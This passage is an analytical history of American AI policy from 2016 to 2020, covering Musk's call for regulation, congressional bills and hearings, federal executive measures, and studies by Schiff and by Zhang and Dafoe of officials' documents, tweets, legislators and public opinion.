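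Higgins reported in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* that Musk wanted a new regulatory body, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration. The FAA stops aircraft makers from cutting corners. Its inspectors check aircraft against standards that engineers developed over decades of crashes, but in 2017 nobody had comparable tests for advanced AI.

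Two governors questioned Musk's call for regulation. Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican who had been cutting regulations, was surprised that Musk wanted rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", according to KUER's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reported that John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, also pressed him for specifics. Musk answered that the government should first find out what AI researchers were achieving, and said that people would be extremely afraid once they knew.

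On a call with Tesla's investors in August, Musk asked for still less. He said the government should have "insight" into AI, which he distinguished from oversight, and then decide which rules it needed. He added that he did not want to stop AI development (Korosec, 2017, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*). His proposal was close to the White House council's 2016 recommendation that companies voluntarily tell the government about important advances, though Musk did not say whether the law should require them to.

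Hickenlooper told NPR that he had spent more time thinking about Musk's warning than about anything else at the meeting, and he worried that someone might use AI to cut off a city's electricity or water. He wanted governors from both parties to work through possible solutions. Others doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology still in development, according to KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017). No state set up the regulator Musk had described.

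CBS News reported that Musk also met privately with three of the governors, and that letting Tesla sell cars directly to customers came up each time. Critics had long suspected him of using his warnings about AI to promote himself. But he was asking for rules that would also apply to his own companies, which is some evidence that his warnings were sincere.

Later that month, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a live broadcast on the platform that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". He did not name Musk, but Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited", Fortune (2017) reported. LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, told NPR that people who feared a robot takeover were projecting human traits onto machines, since the desire to dominate comes from testosterone and AI systems would have none. This did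 not answer the argument about goals, which does not require a desire to dominate. The exchange got a good deal of press, but neither Musk nor Zuckerberg said what a regulator should check, the question Ducey had raised.

### Clinton's alarm and the AI Caucus

Hillary Clinton, who lost the 2016 election to Trump, worried about AI during the campaign but hardly mentioned it in public. In *What Happened* (2017), her account of the election, she cited the warnings of Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and Hawking, and wrote that she came home from every trip to Silicon Valley "more alarmed" about AI. She wrote that her staff dreaded that she would bring up "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa, and that maybe she should have.

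In November 2017 Hillary Clinton told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that as president she would have appointed a "blue ribbon commission" of eminent experts to decide what American policy on AI should be. Brown reported in *Hillary Clinton Reveals How She Would Have Tackled the A.I. Era* that she wanted it to examine the jobs that self-driving vehicles might eliminate and the growing amount of personal data held by companies. She had also written about jobs at length in her book. Manning noted in *Hillary Clinton Says She Should Have Addressed 'Rise of the Robots'* that she feared for truckers and taxi drivers and cited an estimate that automation could put a third of American men aged 25 to 54 out of work by 2050.

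Few politicians have said so plainly that the famous warnings affected them. But Clinton said it after she had lost, when she risked nothing by promising a commission. If her account is accurate, the warnings reached a candidate who came close to the presidency, and her advisers thought voters would find the subject strange. In Kingdon's terms, she was paying attention to the problem, but the politics were unfavourable. The commission she described would mostly have studied work and privacy.

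Other politicians wanted the government to pay attention to AI because they thought the fear was overdone. In May 2017 Representatives John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, founded the AI Caucus, an informal group of interested members. WGBH (2017) described it as a response to the "dire warnings" of Musk and others. The founders wanted to teach their colleagues that self-driving cars and other smart machines were "not evil" and could improve people's lives and help the economy. At a December 2018 event, both were among the speakers who urged Americans to embrace AI rather than fear it, according to Axios' *The Reality of the Artificial* (2018).

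Alarm about an issue can put it on the agenda by provoking people who think the alarm is misplaced. The warnings may have helped create the caucus this way, though its founders also had economic reasons to care about AI.

### Congress studies the subject

Members of Congress mentioned AI more often in the session that began in January 2017 than in any earlier one, according to R Street Institute's *Washington's growing AI anxiety*. The institute, a free-market think tank, thought the members were responding to Americans' worries about their livelihoods. They mostly proposed further study.

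Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, introduced the best known of these proposals, the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, in December 2017. Delaney and Olson sponsored a matching bill in the House. The act would have created an advisory committee in the Department of Commerce with 19 voting members, five of them academics. The committee would have had a year and a half to study more than a dozen subjects, including investment, privacy, worker displacement and the government's own use of AI, but not defence or cybersecurity.

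The R Street Institute praised the sponsors for their moderation but thought 19 people could not cover so much. It preferred smaller committees in several agencies, such as one in the Justice Department on software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical subjects until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The institute warned against writing a definition of AI into law, since experts could not agree on one and future regulators might inherit a bad one. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wanted to go further than Cantwell and create an independent federal commission on AI. The institute expected industry and the political right to block the commission.

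Cantwell introduced her bill five months after Musk told governors to find out about AI before regulating it. The resemblance is little evidence of his influence, because studying a subject first is a common proposal and her advisory committee would have studied mainly economic and social questions. The bill died without a vote when that Congress ended, but Congress put a similar committee into a law three years after she introduced it. Kingdon described solutions that remain available in this way until a better moment.

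Congress learned most about AI from hearings that Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, held from February 2018 in a House subcommittee on information technology. That September they published their conclusions in *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). They counted six congressional hearings on AI since 2016, three of them their own, and wanted more. *Rise of the Machines* covers only AI that performs specific tasks, not general AI.

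They identified four problems:

- **Work.** One study put 47 percent of American jobs at risk, while another found a high risk for only 14 percent of jobs across the OECD countries. Hurd and Kelly concluded that the effect was uncertain and asked governments to improve education and retraining.
- **Privacy.** AI systems need a great deal of personal data, which thieves can steal and companies can reuse for new purposes. Hackers had recently taken the records of about 145.5 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Federal agencies were to check whether existing privacy law covered AI and update it where necessary.
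- **Bias.** They cited ProPublica's investigation of software used in the courts. Government agencies that let AI systems influence important decisions about people were to make sure the systems were "accountable and inspectable".
- **Malicious use.** They described forged videos, cyberattacks and a few stickers that could make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. They told the government to prepare but did not say how.

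For the last of these problems, Hurd and Kelly relied on a 2018 report that OpenAI wrote with other organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. This is the clearest sign in their paper that people who worried about extinction influenced Congress. But the report was about how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might misuse AI, and Hurd and Kelly did not mention the possibility of losing control of AI.

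They mainly recommended more federal money for research. On regulation, they took almost the same position as the Obama administration and started from existing rules. They wanted a widely accepted way to measure the safety of AI products before anyone wrote new rules, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, help devise it. They cited the government's mostly hands-off approach to the internet in the 1990s as a model for AI.

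The House science committee's hearing on 26 June 2018 was more open to long-term questions. Its stated purpose included examining research towards artificial general intelligence, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was a witness. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018) records that Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican who chaired the session, quoted Musk's statement to the governors and his claim that AI posed "vastly more risk" than North Korea. She also asked whether people might one day lose control of machines they had made. She then said that general AI was decades away and that her constituents had "less existential" concerns, such as cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. She had co-sponsored a bill on preparing workers for AI and was introducing another to have NIST support AI development.

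Two years earlier, Nicola Blackwood had opened the Commons inquiry with a remark of Musk's. Both times, a politician used Musk's words as a striking opening, but the proposals that followed dealt with something else. Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on Comstock's subcommittee, was more troubled. He believed AI was "the stuff of dreams" and strongly feared it could also be the stuff of nightmares, but he too spent most of his statement on jobs, biased data and competition with other countries.

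### Demands for a national strategy

By 2018 a growing number of people in Washington were calling for a national AI strategy. Hurd and Kelly wanted "conscious, direct, and spirited leadership" from the Trump administration. World Politics Review's *Why the U.S. Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* made the case in terms of great-power competition and asked whether China was already ahead.

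Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, made the most detailed proposal. *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (New 2018) set out six goals and 40 recommendations. He thought American companies would lose their lead without federal help, because other governments were paying for research, training people and encouraging companies to adopt AI. He asked Congress for at least $200 million more a year for AI research at the National Science Foundation and fellowships for at least 1,000 computer science students annually. He also wanted more visas for foreign specialists and a larger tax credit for companies' research.

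New also wanted the strategy to limit regulation. He asked Congress to reject any general requirement that companies disclose how their algorithms work, any regulator devoted to algorithms, and any ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He proposed "algorithmic accountability" instead, under which companies that use algorithms would be responsible for serious harms but could choose how to prevent them.

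The people who called most loudly for a national AI strategy in 2018 wanted investment and adoption. The many complaints about the lack of a strategy are therefore poor evidence that people wanted protection from AI, although someone who feared AI could also have called for a strategy, with inspections and safety research at its centre.

### No policy, or an uncoordinated one?

CIFAR's survey, published at the end of 2018, left the United States out of its list of countries with AI strategies, while the OECD's 2019 book on AI included it among the countries with national AI initiatives. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from timing, since Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, between the two publications, and only the OECD had a coordinated programme to describe.

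Thierer disagrees that the United States lacked an AI policy. He argues that it had a consistent policy of promoting AI, avoiding restrictions in advance and relying on soft law. This approach came from internet policy. In 1997 the Clinton administration declared that private companies should lead online commerce and that governments should encourage them to regulate themselves. Thierer says that later digital products were "born free", and that officials under Obama and Trump treated AI the same way.

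Thierer's best example is the self-driving car. From 2016 the Department of Transportation published numbered versions of its guidance for manufacturers, reaching version 4.0 in January 2020. The department had considered requiring its approval before companies could sell such vehicles, but took no formal action. Thierer thought the documents read like "friendly advice". Officials under both Obama and Trump worked on them, and companies knew what the government expected.

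Thierer is right that deciding not to regulate is a policy. The 2016 White House report shows that officials made that decision after consulting the public. His account fits 2017 and 2018 less well. A lack of rules can result from either a decision or inattention, and Mnuchin's remark and the empty director's post suggest that inattention was at least part of the reason in those years. Thierer also supports the approach he describes, which gives him a reason to see it as deliberate.

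Before 2019 the United States had policies on AI but no national AI strategy, because nobody had coordinated the policies or set common aims. After February 2019 it had what could reasonably be called a strategy for AI research and adoption. It passed no general law on the risks of AI from 2017 to 2020.

### Four claims about the effects

Advocates made several claims about how the lack of a strategy affected the American debate. These claims are hard to prove, because nobody can observe how the debate would have gone if Trump had published a strategy in 2017.

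In *Why the U.S. Could Fall Behind in the Global AI Race* (2018), New and Cianciolo argued that the lack of a strategy had let people who wanted to restrict AI take over the conversation. They criticized proposals to make companies publish their source code, to require AI systems to explain every decision, and to create a single AI regulator, as Musk wanted. All three proposals had supporters, especially among academics. Thierer lists scholars who had proposed a federal robotics commission or an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration.

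In Congress, the FUTURE of AI Act would have created a committee, Hurd and Kelly prioritized research funding, and the caucus told people not to be afraid of AI. Thierer found that even at the end of 2020 most AI bills aimed to promote the technology. He names one notable exception, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, which would have given the Federal Trade Commission more power over biased or inaccurate automated decisions but did not pass. The claim that restriction was imminent was wrong about Congress, and it came from an advocate who benefited from creating that impression.

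The claim that companies and states set the norms for AI in the absence of a federal policy is partly true. Google published principles for its AI work in June 2018, after employees protested against its contract with the Pentagon. Hurd and Kelly cited a bias-detection tool from the consulting firm Accenture and research on bias at the Partnership on AI, which they called a civil society group although technology companies had founded it. But companies also wrote AI principles in countries with national strategies, so the lack of an American strategy cannot be the only reason they did so.

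States and cities made a few binding rules. California passed a law in 2018 against using undisclosed bots to sell things or influence votes. San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019. From January 2020, Illinois required employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews. These rules covered narrow uses and did not affect most developers.

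California also came closer than Congress to endorsing the long-term warnings. In 2018 its legislature passed a resolution supporting the Asilomar Principles, 23 principles that the Future of Life Institute had drawn up with AI researchers the year before. One of them is that people should plan for catastrophic and existential risks from AI. The resolution matched the campaigners' request exactly, but legislators gave up nothing by passing it, because such resolutions are not binding.

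**By 2018 the debate had largely become one about falling behind China.** The Council on Foreign Relations published a warning that China's ambitions in AI were "the first credible threat" to American technological supremacy. It cited Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who found those ambitions entirely believable. The Belfer Center at Harvard published an argument that AI might even let the Chinese Communist Party claim it had a better model of government. Hurd and Kelly feared that an authoritarian country might overtake the United States and would be less careful about autonomous weapons.

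They reported that China's research spending had risen 200 percent between 2000 and 2015, and that China might overtake the United States by the end of 2018. Both statements were about all research, of which AI was only a small part. At their hearings, executives from the chipmakers Nvidia and Intel said federal research funding was not keeping up with that of other countries. Both companies sold chips that AI researchers depend on, so they stood to gain from a larger research budget.

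The lack of a federal strategy probably did not cause this change in the debate. China's plan of July 2017 would have worried Americans anyway. Japan's Fifth Generation project had worried them in the 1980s, when the United States did have a large AI programme. But the lack of a strategy made the argument about China easier to state, because China had a plan with targets for 2030 and the United States had no equivalent. Fear of China then became the main argument for adopting a federal strategy.

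Because the United States had no federal privacy or AI law, Europe had little competition as a source of binding rules. American companies with European customers had to follow the General Data Protection Regulation from 2018, and Thierer notes that some changed how they handled data as a result. He expected foreign rules to influence American AI developers too.

Europe's rules had their own origins, however. The EU began its work on data protection and robots before there was an American gap to fill, and through 2020 it had mainly proposals and guidelines on AI itself. The United States also helped write international soft law and endorsed the OECD's AI principles in May 2019. The claim was more a prediction than a description, and it rested more on the size of the European market than on federal inaction in the United States.

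### How Washington partly filled the gap

The federal government adopted five main measures between May 2018 and January 2021. All of them gave work to the government itself.

| Measure | What it did or required | Whom it directed |
|---|---|---|
| White House summit on AI, May 2018 | Brought together officials, companies and academics; accompanied the creation of a Select Committee on AI to coordinate research | Federal agencies, through the committee |
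| National Security Commission on AI, August 2018 | Required a study of how to advance AI for national security and defence, with reports to the president and Congress | The commission |
| Executive Order 13859, February 2019 | Told agencies to give AI research priority, share data and computing power, and train workers; ordered work on technical standards and on guidance for regulators | Federal agencies |
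| Budget-office guidance, draft January 2020, final November 2020 | Told agencies to consider the cost to innovation before regulating AI, to consider alternatives to rules, and to report their plans | Federal agencies |
| National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | Created a White House office and an advisory committee; ordered a plan for shared research computing and a voluntary framework for managing risk | Federal agencies |

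None of these measures required private developers to follow safety rules. A company could train and release any AI system without telling the government, as long as it obeyed the laws that already applied to its product.

The 2018 summit was titled "Artificial Intelligence for American Industry", which described its purpose. That September the new committee asked the public how to update Obama's research plan, according to Akin Gump's *Policymakers Focusing in on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Thierer reports that the revised plan of June 2019 kept all seven original strategies, including those on safety and ethics, and added an eighth on partnerships with companies. The safety research the Obama administration had requested therefore remained official policy under Trump, although he rarely spoke of the risks.

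Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in the annual defence bill, and Schmidt chaired it. The commission focused on military and economic competition, although it also had to consider ethics and the law of war. In its final report of March 2021, it told Congress and the president that the country was not prepared "to defend or compete in the AI era", and asked for much more spending. DARPA had already announced in September 2018 that it would spend more than $2 billion on new and existing AI programmes, as Hurd and Kelly noted with approval.

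The February 2019 executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* was the first measure to set common AI aims for the whole government. Trump wanted to increase prosperity and national security and to remove barriers to the use of AI while protecting civil liberties and privacy. The order provided no new money. A year later the administration proposed doubling federal research spending on AI and quantum computing, but in the same budget it proposed cuts to basic research at other agencies. According to Thierer, these agencies included NIST, which was supposed to work on AI standards.

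The guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations for the president, came closest to a policy on risk, but it restricted regulators more than anyone they might regulate. It directed agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and suggested alternatives to rules, such as pilot programmes, voluntary standards and advice for particular industries. Michael Kratsios, the administration's chief technology officer, had explained the thinking at a conference in Lisbon in November 2019, when he said the United States did not need "innovation-killing regulations" to stay true to its values.

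It also encouraged agencies to deal with state laws that were "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative". This was an early sign of interest in federal preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law, though there were few state laws on AI in 2020.

Congress was the last to act, passing a version of the AI in Government Act in December 2020. Schatz and three other senators had introduced the bill in 2018 to help federal agencies use AI. The National AI Initiative Act followed as part of another defence bill, which Trump vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so advocates often attach proposals to it that might never get a vote of their own. The defence argument had similarly helped the education bill of 1958.

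Michael Sellitto, a former White House official then at Stanford, called the new provisions the most substantial AI package that Congress had produced. In Stanford HAI's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he said they showed that Congress was thinking about AI in terms of "national competitiveness". The provisions also directed the White House office to work on unintended effects such as bias. His colleague Andrew Grotto thought NIST's task was especially important: to write a framework that would help a hospital, for example, decide how far its doctors should rely on an AI system's diagnosis. The framework would be voluntary, but Grotto pointed out that most of the largest American firms had adopted NIST's earlier framework for cybersecurity.

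The wish to compete explains most of these measures better than the warnings do. Musk had asked for a government body that would first learn what AI companies were doing and then make rules for them. The government created several bodies in the next three and a half years, but none could require a company to provide information about the systems it was building.

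## Who influenced the American agenda: studies of 2016–2020

Speeches and laws suggest that Washington acted on AI mainly to compete, but a different selection of speeches could suggest another motive. Several political scientists have tried to measure what influenced American AI policy in these years. They counted what officials wrote, compared the public's tweets with those of Congress, emailed thousands of state legislators and polled the public. None set out to test whether warnings about extinction changed policy, so most of their results are only indirect evidence on that question.

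### What federal officials wrote

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, analysed 63 documents on AI from January 2016 to December 2020, about 2,300 pages in total. The federal government had collected them on its website AI.gov, and they included strategies, technical reports, budget papers and requests for information. Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and issue frames they contained. He weighted each document equally when calculating percentages, so that one long report on bias could not distort them.

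He wanted to know which of two approaches to technology policy the officials followed. In the traditional approach, governments promote innovation to increase growth and national power, and rely on experts to tell them how. In what he calls the transformative approach, they pursue social goals such as reducing inequality, take more precautions against harm and give the public a say.

The traditional approach dominated. About 96 percent of the focusing events that officials mentioned were traditional, such as technical advances, a program's victory at a board game or a rival's military plans. Officials also cited statistics, or indicators, to show that a problem existed, and 84 percent of these were traditional. Only ten documents mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Journalists had covered biased facial recognition, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars, but federal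 officials rarely mentioned them.

Schiff also reports that the warnings of Hawking and Musk were "hardly present". The 96 percent figure does not measure this, because he classed expert concerns as traditional, so a paragraph about Hawking's fears would have raised the percentage. A footnote gives better evidence. Officials raised artificial general intelligence as a problem fewer than 63 times, too rarely for Schiff to keep it in his analysis, while they mentioned the 16 problems he did keep 4,689 times.

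Officials used the innovation frame at least once in 59 of the 63 documents, the ethics frame in 57 and the geopolitical frame, which stresses competition between states, in 37. Schiff also counted how often each frame came up within a document, and by that measure innovation was well ahead of ethics. Innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4.

The low figure for geopolitics is surprising, since so many people in Washington were talking about China by 2018. One likely reason is that much of this talk came from Congress, think tanks and the press, while Schiff read mostly papers from executive agencies. The frames also overlap, since an official who wrote that research spending would protect American innovation and international leadership was using both frames.

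Officials often treated ethics as a means to innovation. The Department of Commerce worried in August 2020 that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". The Department of Homeland Security wanted public trust partly to protect its own reputation. The military and intelligence agencies were an unexpected exception. Several wrote about ethics at length, and the Air Force cautioned that AI "is not the solution to every problem".

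### Why ethical aims seldom became measures

The problem officials mentioned most was that the country might miss out on AI's benefits. Just over half of the solutions they proposed addressed this concern through cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, better access to data, and workforce training. They brought up fairness and bias in 41 documents, usually in passing. Fairness, inequality, civil rights, human values and vulnerable groups together made up only about 16 percent of the problems they mentioned.

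Schiff offers three explanations. Two of them apply Kingdon's point that a proposal has to look acceptable and workable.

Some ethical proposals were unacceptable in Washington. Officials repeatedly recommended retraining for workers, but almost none suggested a stronger social safety net or redistributive taxes, although these would help the same people. Schiff found so few of these proposals that he left them out of his count.

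Officials preferred problems that engineers could fix. Privacy seemed to be one of them, but officials had no method for broader ethical questions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in August 2019 that people agreed ethics should be part of AI standards, but "it is not clear how that should be done". The lack of a method was an even greater problem when it came to the fear of losing control of AI.

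Schiff's remaining explanation is that officials writing for the whole government could discuss AI's effects on society, but each agency then interpreted its task in terms of the work it already did. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration knew how to deal with the safety of self-driving cars but had no way to deal with inequality.

These explanations are plausible, but Schiff inferred them from the documents and calls them preliminary. He adds that ethics may have lacked skilled policy entrepreneurs. Some officials also did not want rules, as the White House budget office's guidance to regulators showed.

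Schiff does not regard the pattern as a complete failure either. Officials often proposed impact assessments, technical standards and reporting requirements, which could serve ethical as well as commercial aims. He thinks broad principles may enter policy when engineers turn them into routine checks, even though those checks can seem to have little to do with people's rights.

He did all the labelling himself, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have agreed with him. He also left out congressional hearings, lobbying and private meetings. A scandal or a warning from Hawking might have alarmed legislators without leaving any trace in an agency's technical report.

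### Tweets from the public and Congress

Members of Congress show what has caught their attention sooner than agencies do, because they post about it on social media. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) used their tweets to study whether they follow the public. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 articles from the *New York Times*. He assigned frames by searching for words such as "privacy" for ethics, "startup" for innovation and "China" for competition. He checked 2,000 of the tweets by hand and found that the method worked well overall but missed about three in ten of the public's tweets on ethics.

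Two series of numbers that both rise over three years will appear to be related even if neither affects the other. Schiff therefore compared changes from one week to the next. He also allowed for momentum, since an unusually busy week can affect the count for the following one. In its simplest form his model, of a type called ARIMA, is:

Δyₜ = βΔxₜ + eₜ + θeₜ₋₁

In this equation, yₜ is the number of congressional tweets about AI in week t, xₜ is the number of public tweets about AI that week, and Δ is the change from the week before. The part the model does not explain is eₜ, and θ is the share of the previous week's unexplained part that carries over. Schiff wanted to estimate β, which measures how much congressional tweeting changes in a week when public tweeting changes.

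He measured the public's tweets in standard deviations, which show how far a typical week departs from the average. For all AI tweets, β was 1.49. By his figures, Congress posted an average of 6.66 AI tweets a week, so a rise of one standard deviation in public tweets went with a 22 percent increase in congressional tweets, to about 8.15. The 6.66 figure is puzzling, because 1,477 tweets over 156 weeks is about 9.5 a week, which would make the increase 16 percent. He repeated the calculation for each frame, comparing, for example, the public's tweets about ethics with those of Congress.

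| Subject of the tweets | Congressional tweets in an average week | Extra tweets when the public's output rises by one standard deviation | Increase | Chance of so large a result if there were no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 15% |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 73% |

By convention, researchers call a result significant if the chance in the last column is below 5 percent. Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress only on AI in general and on its economic side. He tested a common hope among advocates of public participation, that ordinary people would make politicians take ethics more seriously, and found little support for it.

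His figures justify a more cautious conclusion about ethics. A result that misses the threshold for statistical significance is not evidence of no effect, and because Congress averaged only about two tweets a week on ethics, the difference between 13 and 20 percent could be due to chance. There was even less data on competition, which Congress tweeted about less than once a week on average.

It is also unclear whether Congress followed the public or the public followed Congress. Schiff found that a one-standard-deviation rise in congressional tweets went with only 2.4 percent more public ones, compared with 22 percent in the other direction, and he treats the difference as a sign that the public influenced Congress. But both percentages describe the same weekly correlation, and the probability of a result that large arising by chance was nearly the same in each direction, at 0.3 and 0.2 percent.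 Congress posted so little about AI that its weekly count varied widely relative to its average, which makes the correlation look larger as a percentage of congressional tweets.

A second method, vector autoregression, uses the past output of each group (the public, Congress and the newspaper) to predict the output of the others. The public accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional tweeting, while Congress and the newspaper accounted for little of the variation in the public's tweeting. However, when Schiff looked only at public tweets from one to three weeks earlier, the effect shrank and was no longer significant. Most of the link is between tweets from the same week, and weekly totals cannot show which group tweeted first.

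Something else may have influenced both Congress and the public. Trump's executive order on AI in February 2019, for example, gave legislators and people who follow AI the same reason to tweet in the same week. Schiff acknowledges this problem but doubts that many outside influences reached Congress or the public except through the news or each other.

His sample also differed from the general public. Twitter users who discuss politics tend to be younger, more educated, more urban and more often male than other Americans, and those who use #AI are probably already interested in the technology. Schiff considers this acceptable because such people are also more likely to contact their representatives. He cites Barberá and colleagues (2019), who found across 100 policy topics that Congress followed its more attentive partisans but not the general public. State politicians seem to behave similarly.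 According to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of research at New York University, they respond to constituents and national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states.

Even a firm link between tweets would be weak evidence of what becomes law. About half of the members of Congress who used Twitter ever mentioned AI, and roughly one in every 750 congressional tweets was about it. The share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost zero at the start of 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, but the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the main bill on biased software, did not pass. The public cannot have been the main cause of that rise, since only about 8 percent of its tweets mentioned ethics at the end of the period.

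Schiff's data cannot show whether the fear of extinction influenced Congress between 2017 and 2019, because he did not code safety as a separate frame. His list of ethics words includes "safe", "human control", "humanity" and "threat", so a tweet about extinction went into the same category as one about biased hiring or the brakes of a self-driving car. He observes that a distinct frame of AI safety, which includes existential risk, became prominent only in the 2020s.

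### An experiment with state legislators

Experiments give much stronger evidence of cause and effect because researchers decide who receives which message. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, also of Purdue, ran one on American state legislators for *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices in late 2021, sending each one of six messages at random. The messages contained a story, expert information or just a description of the think tank, and they stressed either technological competition or ethics. All invited the legislator to an online seminar about AI.

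*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about the growing competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for the seminar or attended it.

Compared with offices that received only the description, those that received expert information engaged 28 percent more, and those that received a story engaged 34 percent more. Stories worked at least as well as expert information, though the difference is too small to show that they worked better. This is notable because governments usually respond to a complicated technology by hiring experts and setting up task forces. Ethics attracted as much interest as competition from both parties.

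Legislators were more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed any AI laws, or if their legislature had full-time staff and long sessions. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, since the legislatures with the fewest resources most need information about AI but are the least likely to look at it.

The experiment is the best evidence from this group of studies that a message about AI can cause politicians to pay attention. It also suggests that a general lack of interest among politicians does not explain why federal officials wrote so little about scandals. But clicking a link commits a legislator to nothing, and a staff member may have done the clicking. The emails went to state legislators, who do not write federal policy, a year after the period that Schiff's other studies cover. None of the stories described in the published accounts was about machines escaping human control. Musk's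 warnings were short, vivid and easy to retell, which may help explain why the politicians who chaired hearings in London and Washington opened with them. But the experiment did not compare such a warning with the story of Williams's arrest.

### What the public thought

Politicians might also have acted because voters were worried. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Baobao Zhang was a doctoral student at Yale. Allan Dafoe, who had earlier defended worries about existential risk against Etzioni, now directed a centre at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

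They found that 41 percent of Americans supported the development of AI and 22 percent opposed it, while the rest were neutral or did not know. Support was much higher among people with degrees, high incomes or programming experience. Opinion changed little over the next few years. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports answers to a similar question from 82 weekly surveys between 2020 and 2022, in which average support never fell below the midpoint of the scale.

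Far more people, 82 percent, agreed that AI or robots should be "carefully managed". Advocates of regulation could cite this figure, but it is weak support for any particular law, because careful management is hard to disagree with and the question did not mention costs. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) also reported that only 26 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 41 percent for technology companies. A politician who proposed a federal regulator would have had to persuade voters who trusted the industry more than the government.

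Zhang and Dafoe also asked about 13 problems that AI might cause. Respondents rated all of them as important, with privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and online manipulation near the top. They rated an AI failure that killed at least a tenth of humanity as less important than machines that unintentionally acted against their users' values, for example by injuring someone. Zhang and Dafoe think this was because respondents considered the catastrophe improbable. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents placed the harmful effects of AI among the less likely and less severe of 15 global risks over the next ten years.

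The same people were much more worried about advanced AI. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than a typical person. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, 34 percent thought such machines would harm humanity on balance, including 12 percent who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. Only 26 percent expected a good outcome. The median respondent gave such machines a 54 percent chance of arriving by 2028, while the White House had called general AI very unlikely within 20 years. Women were less willing than men to support developing advanced AI, although some critics had said that mainly men worried about it.

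It is strange that respondents expected such machines within ten years and feared their effects, but still ranked AI low among the risks of the decade. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have expected the harm to come later. Many respondents had also not thought much about the subject. Most of those asked did not think that Google Search or Google Translate uses AI.

Zhang and Dafoe used the survey to test the effect of the famous warnings directly. They told all respondents that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race, then randomly assigned some to read a short news article. One version quoted a National Security Council official on the need to stay ahead of China, another quoted Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and a third quoted Hawking on using AI for everyone's good instead of destroying civilisation. Respondents then said whether the United States should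 invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China, even if that reduced its lead.

The article with Musk's warning slightly reduced support for military investment. Neither Hawking's appeal nor the official's had a detectable effect on people's policy preferences. The articles also made different arguments, so this does not show that Musk was more persuasive than Hawking. One short article may be too little to change a reader's mind, especially if the reader has heard the warning before. Still, the result counts against the idea that a warning from a well-known scientist was enough to make the public demand a new policy. It is also more credible because Dafoe and his colleagues reported it even though they wanted people to take the risk seriously.

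Zhang and Dafoe thought that public opinion had not yet had much influence on discussions of AI policy, and federal documents support this view. Schiff found that officials referred to public opinion in only 13 of the 63 documents and hardly ever cited a poll. They usually mentioned the public as people to educate or reassure, and gave detailed roles only to experts from government and industry. In *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), the dissertation that grew into his later papers, Schiff concluded that the American agenda was still "primarily expert-driven". The public could still have had some influence on what members of Congress tweeted about, because people can draw attention to a subject without having any say in what the government does about it.

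### Can Galanos and Schiff both be right?

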